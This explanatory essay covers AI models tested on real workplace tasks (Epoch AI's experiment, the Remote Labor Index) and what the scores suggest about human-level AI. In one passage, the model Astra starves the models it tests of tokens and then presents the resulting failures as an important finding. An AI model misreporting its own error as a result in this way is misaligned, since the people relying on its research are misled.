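Work is a tougher test than most benchmarks because employers pay for whole pieces of work. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tried to hand some of their own work to AI models. Stewart writes that they gave six models 11 tasks each, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without help.

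*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Their work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. A task is ready to hand over only at 100%, so a human employee who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it or start again.

The models did well when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and badly when it called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable was given plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to find the point. A human research assistant might make either mistake in the first week, but one who could code as well as Astra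 probably wouldn't.

The result was the same for newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. This makes the verdict less damning, because a test that drops the tasks models can do leaves only the ones they fail.

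### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The judges agree with each other over 94% of the time.

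| Reported | Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of the first group | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gives Fable 5's score.

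Some of the early rise came from better equipment. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the models tested in July had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work like a demanding client until the first agent improved it. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the other two models could spend up to $50.

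Steady progress can produce a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, even though it looks like the crossing of a threshold. Suppose every project has ten parts and the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. A model that gets each part right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects. At 83% it completes about 16%, and at 91.5% about 41%. The share of bad parts in this example roughly halves each time, from 31% to 17% to 8.5%. A model can likewise meet 65% of Epoch's criteria and finish nothing, since 0.65 multiplied by itself ten times is about 1%.

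Nobody has measured how an ordinary freelancer would score on this index. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from people who averaged 2,341 hours on Upwork and presumably left out their worst work. If a second freelancer did the same 240 projects, judges would surely prefer the original fairly often, so human level is below 100%. On the other hand, the index leaves out work that involves talking to a client, which is a large part of many jobs and may be harder for AI.

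### Which idea fits the record

The models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they can't be trusted with a pilot experiment. Mollick, a business professor, calls this "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but still falls well short of people in some areas.

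This is what one would expect if human ability is a bundle. The July results that 新智元 reports also fit this view, because projects that took people longer weren't consistently harder for AI. If people and machines were progressing along the same scale, jobs that are hard for one should generally be hard for the other.

The scale still describes the overall trend, since newer models do better on nearly everything. The idea that a mind is either general or not fits the evidence least well. Its defenders can say that today's models are still below the threshold, and the workplace tests don't contradict this. But they must then accept that systems below the threshold can refute a 27-year-old hypothesis and do two-fifths of a sample of freelance projects, which leaves much less for the threshold to explain.

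The three ideas also differ on what would count as crossing the threshold. To test for a difference in kind, researchers could remove every text about some field from a model's training data, give the model the problems that led people to found the field, and see whether it reinvents the field. A convincing test would need a field of intermediate breadth, because a narrow one might require only a new combination of old ideas and a broad one would defeat most people too. The model should also improve afterwards at unrelated kinds of work, without new training for each.

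If the human-level threshold is a point on a scale, a model crosses it by overtaking people on a common measure. The Remote Labor Index has an Elo rating that puts the professionals at 1,000. Fable 5.2 equals or beats them on 41.3% of projects, which would give it a rating of about 940 by the usual formula if a tie counts as a win. It would draw level at 50%. By this measure it is very close to the threshold, even though a client who hired it would have to reject most of its work.

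If human ability is a bundle of separate abilities, each task has its own human-level threshold, and AI can reach each one at a different time. At Epoch, AI had reached the threshold for making basic charts by October 2026, but it hasn't yet reached the one for planning experiments.
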